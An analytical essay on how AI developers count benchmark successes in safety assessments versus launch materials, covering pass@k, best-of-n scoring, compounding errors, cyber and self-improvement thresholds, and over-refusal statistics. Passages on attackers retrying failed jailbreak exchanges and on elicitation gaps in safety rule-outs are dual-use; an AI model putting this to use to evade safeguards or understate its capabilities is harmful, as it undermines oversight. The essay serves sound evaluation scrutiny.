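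The same launch table includes a less flattering result: Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time on 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. One attempt per flaw would give a multiple of 5%, so the 39.0% is presumably an average over several attempts. A launch team that wanted only the biggest number would have reported the share of flaws that Astra exploited at least once.

### AI research

The charge has more force here, because OpenAI used the same tests in both GPT-5.6 documents and drew encouraging conclusions in one and cautious conclusions in the other. These are the scores OpenAI gave in the launch post:

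| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real research bugs | 50.0% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Writing efficient code for OpenAI's chips | 29.3% | 61.1% | 49.2% |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | 2.65% | 9.69% | 14.5% |
| Post-training small models | 38.8% | 50.3% | 51.5% |

Sol beat GPT-5.5 on all four tests, so "across the board" is true as a comparison, but Sol's absolute scores were more modest. On the third test, Sol scored 9.69%, meaning it cut the training time by about a tenth. The best human solution cited in the card cuts it by 72.38%. On the fourth, Sol closed about half the gap between the untrained small models and the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. An engineer could reasonably call these results a large improvement and still say they fall short of what a strong research engineer can do. The strict charge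 fails because OpenAI never told customers that Sol could carry out the full post-training recipes mentioned in the card.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement depends on how much a model helps the company's researchers, and the GPT-5.6 launch post gave evidence of that help. Researchers were using the model to diagnose failures, run experiments and interpret results. During internal testing, average daily output tokens per active researcher were more than twice the highest level seen with GPT-5.5. OpenAI conceded that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own", but they bear on the threshold at least as directly as a test on small models does. OpenAI still left them out of the system card's self-improvement assessment, which relied on test scores and an outside review by METR. The launch post's discussion of AI research also didn't mention that OpenAI had ruled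 out High capability in self-improvement, although the post repeated elsewhere what OpenAI had ruled out for cybersecurity and biology.

There is a second difference, in how hard OpenAI pushed the model. The launch post introduced Ultra, which runs four agents in parallel by default, as OpenAI's "highest-capability setting". The launch table has Ultra scores for three tests:

- BrowseComp, a test of finding information online: 92.2%, up from 90.4% with one agent
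- Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work: 91.9%, up from 88.8%
- SEC-Bench Pro, which tests the discovery of software flaws: 74.3%, up from 71.2%

OpenAI didn't give an Ultra score for any self-improvement test in that table or mention the setting in the card's account of those tests, even though its framework calls for the highest system settings when it looks for dangerous capabilities. The omission may not matter much, because Ultra added only two or three points where OpenAI reported it. A similar gain on the debugging test would be about one more bug out of 41. OpenAI also found that more reasoning sometimes made results worse in the post-training test. But it published no threshold for the debugging test, so nobody outside the company can say whether one more bug would have mattered.

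OpenAI also seems to count success differently in its safety assessments of cybersecurity and AI research. Terra's 67.8% on the debugging test doesn't correspond to a whole number of bugs out of 41, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit. On ExploitBench, it pools five attempts. If it also pooled debugging attempts, counting a bug as fixed when any attempt fixed it, the scores could only stay the same or rise. The clearest inconsistency in counting is therefore within the safety reports. OpenAI could argue that an attacker needs only one working exploit while a research assistant has to be useful day after day, but neither card makes that argument.

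GPT-6 Astra comes closest to meeting the strict definition of the charge. In September OpenAI called it "the best model for software engineering to date" and listed a score of 74.1% on DeepSWE, a test of long engineering tasks in real codebases. In the card, OpenAI described a slightly higher score, 78.05% on research bugs, as solving "only a subset" of difficult tasks. Both kinds of work require a model to find its way around a large body of unfamiliar code, and the scores are within four points of each other, but a reader who saw only the descriptions would expect a much wider gap.

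Even so, "best to date" is only a comparison, and it would be true of a model that solved 30% if every other model solved less. Fixing the research bugs is also more specialised work. The two descriptions show that OpenAI uses more favourable words for customers, but not that it would have called 78% on DeepSWE a failure or 74% on the research bugs a success. Readers can no longer check this directly for Astra, because OpenAI dropped the self-improvement scores from its launch table in September.

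The GPT-6.2 models, launched in November, raise a similar unresolved question. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI told customers GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI rated Astra High in self-improvement and Sol below High. This isn't a contradiction, since two models can tie at coding and differ at research, but OpenAI still has to explain why it rated them differently.

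### Biology

For biology, OpenAI advertised Sol's 28.7% on GeneBench Pro, up from 12% for GPT-5.5, as a sign of "broad gains across scientific research". In the card, it ruled out Critical capability partly because Sol scored 7.6% on the protein-binding test, where the indicative threshold was 30%. The GeneBench Pro score can't be compared with that threshold, because GeneBench Pro tests long analyses of genetic and other biological data rather than predictions about which protein will bind.

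The scores in the launch table and the card also did not move together between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The GeneBench Pro score in the September launch table rose from 32.3% to 37.1%, while the protein-binding score in the card fell from 7.6% to 0.0%. Two other scores barely changed. In the launch table, LifeSciBench, a broader test of life-science work, went from 59.9% to 60.3%, and the safety test on virus shells went from 0.529 to 0.528.

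OpenAI also used a peak-performance rule in the biology assessment. It tested an ordinary version of Astra and a version without the usual refusals, then compared the better result with the threshold, which makes it harder to rule out a dangerous capability. On the test of mutations in a human protein, for example, it used the ordinary version's score of 0.40 instead of the 0.35 from the version without refusals.

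### How much the setup changes a score

OpenAI noted under the tables in the GPT-6 Astra launch post that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the highest score across the settings for how long the model thinks. Reporting the maximum raises the score a little even when extra thinking makes no difference, because it also picks out lucky runs. If five settings had the same true score and each measurement had a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five measured scores would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

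Other choices matter much more. In each row of the table below, the model and the test are the same, and only the setup or the counting rule differs.

| Model and test | Stricter rule or setup | More generous rule or setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, BrowseComp | 90.4% (one agent) | 92.2% (several agents) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitGym | 24.9% (two hours) | 33.7% (six hours) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent Chrome flaws | 5.5% (at most 300 turns) | 11.5% (looser limits) |
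| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% (one attempt) | 68.7% (best of four) |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% (one attempt) | 99.2% (best of four) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular's attack scenarios | 28% (average) | 7 of 11 (solved at least once) |
| GPT-6 Astra, Irregular's attack scenarios | 59% (average) | 9 of 10 (solved at least once) |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% (standard software) | 99.9% (OpenAI's context features) |

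OpenAI published both figures in every row but the last. The scores from Irregular, an outside security company, come from the system cards, so readers of those safety reports could see the generous count as well as the average.

The SRE-Bench results show how often each model could solve a program it had first failed if given more attempts. The test has 262 compiled programs, and a program counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives. Sol solved 55.9% on one attempt. If every program were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have solved 1 − (0.441)^4, or 96.2%, within four. It actually solved 68.7%, leaving 82 programs unsolved. With three more attempts, Sol solved only about 29% of the programs it would fail the first time. Astra solved about 93% of its first-time failures this way, and only two programs remained unsolved after all four attempts.

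So when Sol failed at one of these programs, it was usually because it couldn't solve it, whereas Astra could usually succeed on another try. If OpenAI had written that both models "cannot reliably" reverse-engineer software, that would have been true of Sol and arguably true of Astra, but it would have hidden the difference that matters most to anyone worried about a persistent attacker.

The biggest change in the table comes from using different software with the model, not from repeated attempts. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps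 in view during a long task.

In the launch post, OpenAI gave only the 99.9% and wrote that Astra "saturates" the test. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That is a fair argument for reporting the higher number, since customers will use the model with OpenAI's software. But the footnote mentions the changes only for Astra, so the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in the same row may have been obtained without them.

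The ARC-AGI-3 result is the clearest case of a launch headline built on peak performance. It doesn't support the charge of a double standard, because no capability threshold depends on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI never described the same result as a failure in a safety report. It is more useful as a warning about elicitation. If different software can remove nearly all of a model's failures on one test, a rule-out based on a test with plain software may badly underestimate what the model can do. For the cybersecurity assessment of Astra, OpenAI used its standard coding software at the Ultra setting, with web access and dozens of subordinate agents. It did not describe the setup in comparable detail for the debugging test, on which Astra fell short of the High threshold.

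Even on a test with the same name, a model's score may change between two launches. In July OpenAI reported that Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro and 33.7% on ExploitGym. In September it reported 78.5%, 79.1% and 30.3%. OpenAI had revised the scoring of ExploitBench and the grading of SEC-Bench Pro. On ExploitGym it had removed the time limit, which might have raised the score, but it had also cut the model off from the internet and stopped it from installing software. It may also have tested a later version of Sol. The gaps of several points between the July card and the September launch post are therefore not evidence of a double standard.

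### A launch figure for consistent success

OpenAI has also quoted a reliability measure to customers. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-6.2 that GPT-6.2 Astra had answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five independent attempts. The benchmark, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tests work with real spreadsheets and reports, such as calculating what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport.

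The 62.5% is a pass^5 score, which counts a question only if Astra answered it correctly in all five attempts. Astra's average over single attempts was between 62.5% and 92.5%, with the upper figure requiring it to get every remaining question right four times out of five. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once was between 62.5% and 100%. OpenAI therefore quoted the lowest of the three figures, although Artificial Analysis may have set the scoring rule, in which case OpenAI only chose to repeat the result.

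Another benchmark at the same launch, Harvey LAB-AA, was strict in a different way. Its main measure gives a zero to any piece of legal work that contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Customers who want a model for spreadsheets or legal drafting have good reason to care about consistency, since they would have to find and correct the bad answers themselves. But OpenAI also advertised a score that gives partial credit for unfinished work on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments.

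## The case for requiring reliable success before calling a model dangerous

Many attackers, like businesses, would want a model that works every time. Someone who uses a model to run a cyberattack or guide a laboratory project needs it to complete a long task at a price they can afford, often without an expert to catch its mistakes. If the model can't do that, its occasional successes may not make anyone more dangerous.

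### Doing the whole job

Some capability thresholds are defined by whether a model can do a worker's job. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic set a threshold for AI research that a model could meet either by being able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company or by dramatically accelerating progress. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into separate levels.

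A person in that job has to finish most of the work, and colleagues have to be able to build on it. If the job involves twenty tasks a week and a model gets 78% of them right, GPT-6 Astra's score on research bugs, four or five tasks go wrong every week. Unless the model flags them, somebody has to check all twenty. On this reading, "fully automate" includes a reliability requirement, and so does "automating end-to-end cyber operations" in OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic still compares models with employees, and it ruled out the AI research threshold for Claude Opus 5 partly because the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers".

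The case for requiring reliable success relies on a distinction between models that assist people and models that act alone, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) support in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. A person who reviews a model's work before it takes effect catches many of the errors, but when the model acts alone, each error becomes a failure. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may therefore be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

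But a model can contribute to severe harm without replacing anybody. Anthropic's current AI research threshold concerns the rate of progress, and OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement concerns how much an assistant helps researchers. An operation can also be automated even if most of its attempts fail. Spammers, for example, automate their campaigns even though nearly every message they send gets no reply. The labour-replacement reading fits thresholds that name a job but is much less convincing for thresholds about helping people or finding software flaws.

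### Reliability as a separate property

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton also tested whether reliability improves as models become more capable. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions.

Their measure of outcome consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores. A task scores 1 if the model always or never solves it, 0.64 if the model solves it 90% of the time, and 0 if the model solves it half the time. A model that fails every task on every run would therefore get a perfect score, because the measure captures only repeatability.

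The researchers combined consistency with two other properties: how well a model handles small changes to a task, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. This overall reliability score improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. These results show that a high average score is weak evidence of dependability, though they come from only two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, and can't establish that the same is true for exploit development or biology.

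Separating reliability from capability also creates a problem for developers. A model that solves a task in two runs out of five would have the capability despite being unreliable, and a capability threshold would seem to concern whether the model has the capability.

The comparison with safety engineering has a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Regulators demand reliability from aircraft because failures kill people. A cyberattack or an attack with a pathogen does harm when it succeeds, so an equally cautious regulator would worry about even rare successes.

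### Long tasks multiply errors

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps can look impressive in a demonstration and still be almost useless for a long operation. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing them all is p^n, as with pass^k. Over 32 steps, 90% success per step gives a 3.4% chance of finishing, and 99% gives 72%. For an even chance, the model needs about 97.9% at each step.

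The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. If every step were equally hard and independent, those results would correspond to 98.9% and 95.1% success per step, so an improvement of less than four points per step would have more than tripled the completion rate. The same arithmetic that makes a model with 90% success per step look harmless also implies that a modest improvement can make it much more dangerous. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, though, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

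OpenAI applies similar reasoning to biology. It hypothesizes that a major shift in capability is most likely once success at each step passes "a relatively high threshold". Yet it required a score of only 30% on the protein-binding test, and a model with that success rate at each step would almost always fail a long chain of unchecked steps. The 30% requirement makes more sense if a laboratory tests the model's choices before the next step begins.

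Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, extended the multiplication argument to tasks without clearly defined steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks at most about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

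Ord used METR's data. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. METR inferred that even models that sometimes succeed at difficult tasks "cannot reliably perform tasks of moderate length".

### When agents correct their errors

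The obvious objection is that a mistake at one step need not ruin the task. An agent can notice the mistake and repair it. The effect on the 32-step example is large:

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Effective success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4% |
| Half | 95% | 19% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 72% |

The multiplication argument depends heavily on how often agents repair their errors, and the evidence is mixed. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, reports that most agents eventually recovered when the environment made an error obvious. For example, every agent setup that began to starve found food in the end. But recovery often took much trial and error, and agents did worse when they had to prepare for later stages or remember details without an error message to prompt them. An attacker gets many error messages when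 debugging an exploit but far fewer when trying to stay hidden.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that success depends less on the underlying model than it used to and more on the system around it, including how that system catches failures. This weakens a rule-out based on compounding errors, because an attacker may build a better system than the evaluators did. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring an agent's whole run instead of only its final result, which would at least show whether the agent failed because it never noticed its mistake or because it couldn't fix it.

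Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that there are fewer ways to recover as a task proceeds, because later steps rely on earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that earlier errors tend to make later ones more likely. It estimates that something like this occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of household tasks, but notes that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

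Steps also differ in difficulty. On a second simulated network with 23 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 in three of ten attempts and never finished. If its failures had been spread evenly over the steps, runs that reached step 21 would nearly always have finished. A few very hard steps near the end seem a better explanation, in which case completing the easy steps more reliably wouldn't help much.

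Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data in which an agent's risk of failure falls as it works. If T is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t becomes 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k. The constant-rate model has k = 1, while estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6.

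| Task length | Success rate if k = 1 | Success rate if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of T | 93% | 84% |
| T | 50% | 50% |
| Four times T | 6% | 20% |

Under Ord's correction, an agent would succeed considerably more often on long tasks than simple multiplication suggests, but less often on short ones. With k = 0.6, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks less than a thousandth as long as T. Ord calls estimates at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

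Even the fall in risk may be only apparent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk of failure. As tasks get longer, a growing share of the successes comes from the easy ones, so the average risk appears to decline. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's public data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For five frontier models in an older release of the data, the results suggested a rising risk instead. These findings rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, and in the newer release they depend on how METR obtained its human completion times.

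Zhao also cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated runs in METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model succeeded on all its attempts at a task or on none, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A model with a poor average on long tasks may therefore be reliable on some of them. This weakens the multiplication argument, because an attacker who can choose among targets may need only one that the model handles well.

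### The cost and visibility of repeated attempts

OpenAI argued most explicitly for measuring consistency when it explained why it scored CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on web applications, by pass@1. It said consistency affects how much it costs to find flaws and whether an attacker can evade systems that look for "scaled attempts".

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. A success takes about 1.1 attempts at a 90% success rate, 20 at 5%, and about 29 for the 32-step task at 90% per step. *Agent economics: a BOTEC on feasibility*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Ord's original model to argue that an agent's cost per success rises exponentially with task length, while a person's rises in proportion to it. If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, a successful four-hour task would take it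 16 attempts, or 64 hours of work. With k = 0.6 it would take about 20 hours, still five times the length of the task.

But two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in consistency. With three runs of each of the 34 challenges, OpenAI had 102 attempts to average. Imagine two models that each succeed in 51 of them:

| | Results on 17 challenges | Results on the other 17 | pass@1 | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
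|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Model A is perfectly consistent, while an attacker willing to try three times could use Model B to break into every application. OpenAI's label for the test, "consistency in operations", would better fit pass^3, the figure in the last column.

The score also doesn't measure the price of an attempt or whether a defender would have noticed it, the two things OpenAI wanted consistency to indicate. The model has to probe each application remotely, so even a successful first attempt could involve many suspicious requests. OpenAI's experts also considered the flaws in the test relatively straightforward, so a good score is weak evidence of consistency against harder targets.

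OpenAI makes a related claim about its safeguards. It expects serious cyber misuse to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and argues that if each needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's costs would rise exponentially. That is true if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. With a 90% chance of success at each of 32 exchanges, an attacker who had to start over after each failure would need about 281 exchanges on average. An attacker who could repeat only the failed exchange would need about 36. How much work unreliability adds therefore depends on whether the attacker can save their progress, and that extra work may be trivial when the potential gain is large.

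### Users who cannot recognise a wrong answer

A low success rate limits a model's danger more if the user can't tell which attempts succeeded. A novice who receives one sound laboratory procedure and two flawed ones may be unable to tell which is sound, and may discover a mistake only after using up time and materials. Thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 concern this kind of user, someone with basic technical training.

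The novice could ask the model how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right, and it discriminates well if it reports more confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the novice choose between answers. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

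Studies of novices in biology give both sides some support. Musheno's article for CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The model's errors evidently didn't stop it from helping. But he also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage process. That trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

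The argument is weaker for users with some expertise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computational experience. Such a person may be unable to judge the model's code but still able to test its predictions in the lab. In cybersecurity, even a beginner can often see whether an exploit has worked.

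### Thresholds that would trigger too easily

If every isolated success counted, developers would have to call many models dangerous even though they barely change what an attacker can do. As Musheno puts it, "an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability". He argues that evaluators should compare what a particular person or group can do with the model against what they could already do with their own skills, money and tools.

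A one-success standard could set a very low bar for calling a model dangerous. Irregular also ran the older model, GPT-5.5, on 205 of its challenges involving unknown flaws in real products. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of them, and it had already found the most severe flaws that Sol later found. A rule that counted any new exploit for a commercial product would have treated both models as dangerous, along with any earlier model that had produced one. The threshold would then no longer help developers decide which models needed the strictest protections.

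This is a good reason to ignore trivial successes, but it doesn't establish that a dangerous success has to be repeatable. A model that reliably explains what is in every textbook gives an attacker almost nothing, while one working exploit for a major browser could help an attacker a great deal, even if the model needed fifty attempts to produce it.

Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and admits that they "can create friction for benign users". Anthropic relaxed one restriction for similar reasons. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's decision to let all users search source code for flaws, because finding bugs is a core part of developing secure software. Anthropic continued to block the same search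 in compiled programs, which people often examine when they don't have the source code.

The size of that burden depends on how precisely developers target their safeguards. In OpenAI's test of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.4 Thinking wrongly refused about 30%, GPT-5.5 about 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%, even though OpenAI treated Sol as High capability in biology. The improvement came with a drop in the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests, from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for Sol.

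## The case that occasional success is enough

An attacker can throw away every failed attempt and keep the one that worked. If a model writes a working exploit once in 50 tries, someone who runs 200 independent copies at once has a 98% chance of getting at least one. The failures use up computer time, but they don't make the exploit any weaker, and the attacker can use it on other machines with the same flaw without going back to the model.

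A success is also better evidence than a failure. Once someone has confirmed that a model did a task, it is hard to argue that the model can't do it. A failure may mean that the model can't do the task, but it may also mean that a tool broke, the prompt was confusing, or the evaluators gave up too soon. A model with a 10% success rate will fail all of ten attempts about 35% of the time. METR (2024) accounted for this difference in its testing advice, which told evaluators to separate real failures from "spurious" ones. They could then fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch over the problem and carry on, or count the run as a success.

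### One attempt or several

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, similarly objected that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. He argued that this understates how useful the models are, because people doing real work often get many attempts or "can easily pick the best of several outputs".

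The argument that occasional success is enough is more convincing when successful attempts are easy to identify. A researcher trying to make a training program run faster can time ten versions and keep the fastest, but picking the best of ten proposed research directions may take as much expertise as writing a proposal.

OpenAI and Anthropic already allowed many attempts when testing hacking ability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded that Anthropic reported pass@30 on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reported pass@12 on its version, but often pass@1 on self-improvement. A model that succeeded in 5% of attempts at every challenge would score 5% at pass@1, 46% at pass@12 and 79% at pass@30. Both companies evidently had no objection in principle to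 counting the best of many attempts, so they owed readers a reason for not doing so in AI research.

### How Google DeepMind's score rose from 0.15 to 0.73

Stein-Perlman's best example is Google DeepMind, which he said had also started by scoring single attempts. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow for multiple attempts and got about 0.72.

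The test was RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. DeepMind used five and left out two that need internet access. A score of 0 on a task means the model did no better than the poor but valid solution it started with, and 1 means it matched a good solution written by a person.

The higher figure comes from the May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which gives an average of 0.73 and says that Google had "corrected" the result, using METR's methodology. The card Google first published on April 16 has no RE-Bench score, so the lower figure, 0.15, probably comes from a version published between those dates. Stein-Perlman's post is the only source for the exact number, but the May card supports it indirectly because Google left in a sentence from the earlier analysis, which put the model's average at "roughly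 10-30% of human expert performance".

In June 2025 DeepMind described the method in more detail. It assumed that the model had 32 hours for each task, which it could divide into 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. DeepMind recorded more runs than that, 64 short and 24 long. To find the expected result of 43 short runs, it drew 43 scores at random from the recorded ones, kept the highest, and repeated the draw many times. It did the same for the long runs, drawing 16 scores each time. The result is a best-of-n score, with n equal to 43 or 16.

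Scoring a model by its best run instead of its average can raise its score several times over without any change in the model. Suppose the model makes no progress in nine runs out of ten, scoring 0, and matches the human solution in the tenth, scoring 1. Its average score is 0.1, but the best of 43 runs will match the human solution about 99% of the time.

DeepMind made one exception to counting the model's best run. In one task, the model has no access to its own score and can't identify its best run, so DeepMind averaged all the runs. This exception makes the method more credible, because the model gets credit for its best run only where it could have identified that run.

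Even with the correction, Google still ruled out the threshold for fully automating AI research in the May card because the model was "far from matching human performance". It judged that the model had probably not reached the lower threshold either, citing its "poor median performance" on RE-Bench. The median describes a typical run, which matters little to a researcher who can start 43 runs in the evening and use the best one in the morning.

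By June DeepMind gave a better reason. It acknowledged that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. But it had set its alert threshold above human performance because RE-Bench tasks are short and require little background knowledge. That argument is about whether the test resembles real research, so it would hold even if the model succeeded every time.

Google's coding score for customers followed a more generous rule than the original safety score. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Google's software made several attempts and had the model choose the best one. Most of the other benchmark scores in the card were pass@1, meaning they allowed only one attempt, so Google did not generally report peak performance to customers.

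DeepMind already allowed many attempts in its safety tests in other areas. In cybersecurity, it counted a challenge as solved if any of 10 to 50 attempts succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of the medium and hard challenges in DeepMind's main new set. DeepMind said the model was unable to complete roughly half of such challenges "consistently", but under its counting rule, the model had failed every attempt at the unsolved ones. "Consistently" therefore implied more capability than the results showed, as did OpenAI's use of "reliably" for GPT-5.6.

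DeepMind seems to have been stricter in its tests of situational awareness, which measure whether a model can work out and use facts about its surroundings. The May card says that the model never succeeded in 50 trials on eight of the eleven challenges, so it must have succeeded at least once on the other three. The summary counts only two as solved.

METR's way of combining runs, which could lift Gemini's score from 0.15 to 0.73, may also explain part of another gap that Stein-Perlman found. On a subset of RE-Bench, Anthropic gave its Sonnet 3.6 model a score of 0.21, while METR had given the same model 0.51. Stein-Perlman attributed the difference to poor elicitation by Anthropic, but he acknowledged in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, that METR's reporting method seemed complicated and that he hadn't looked into it.

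### Anthropic's ten tries

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Stein-Perlman quotes its reasoning that if a model passes a task even one time in ten, a developer can probably make it succeed far more often without much effort. The passage probably comes from the first version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in September 2023. The company kept this standard for Claude 3 the following year. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quotes the threshold in that model's card as passing at least half of the tasks "with at least 10% pass rate".

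Anthropic applied the rule to five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. To reach 50%, a model had to pass three of them. The table shows how often a model would do that if it had the same success rate on all five tasks and its attempts were independent.

| Success rate per attempt | Reaches 50% with ten tries per task | Reaches 50% with one try per task |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.1% |
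| 10% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

A model with a 10% success rate would usually reach the threshold under the old ten-try rule, but would almost never reach the same threshold with one try. A developer that switches from ten tries to one therefore has to lower the threshold a lot to keep the test equally sensitive. Stein-Perlman complained in his earlier post that Anthropic's threshold for one test was too high for a score based on single tries. He also admitted that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about using pass@1, and that he could not yet state that person's view convincingly.

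One possible defence is that the ten-try rule was only meant as an early warning. Anthropic distinguished "red-line" tests, which show that a model needs stronger protections, from "yellow-line" tests. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes yellow-line tests as easier tests, designed so that any model that fails them would also fail the red-line test. Generous counting makes sense for an early warning, because a false alarm leads to more testing, while a missed alarm may lead to an unsafe release. A developer could accept ten tries for the warning and still require more consistency before concluding that the model is dangerous. But that doesn't justify using one try to rule out danger, since a warning missed at that stage may lead to an unsafe release.

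IAPS also pointed out that a threshold of this form is hard to translate into risk to society, but a 90% pass rate would be just as hard to translate.

Anthropic's reason for the rule is that when a model succeeds occasionally and a verifier can identify the successes, a developer can collect them and train the model to produce more like them. A 10% success rate over 1,000 attempts yields about 100 examples to train on. If the model never succeeds, the developer has to find the solution some other way.

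Later research gives this some support. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models often solved more problems with a very large number of attempts. They concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to give solutions they could already find occasionally. If that holds for dangerous tasks, a model's occasional success today is a good sign that it will succeed regularly after the next round of training. Mainly the developer and anyone with a copy of the model's weights could do that training. An ordinary customer can only make repeated attempts at the existing success rate.

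### What repeated attempts achieve

Researchers have measured the effect of repeated attempts for years, mostly in programming and mathematics. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) reports that an OpenAI model solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) reports a similar result for real software bugs. An open model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, overtaking the best single-attempt system at the time, which fixed 43%.

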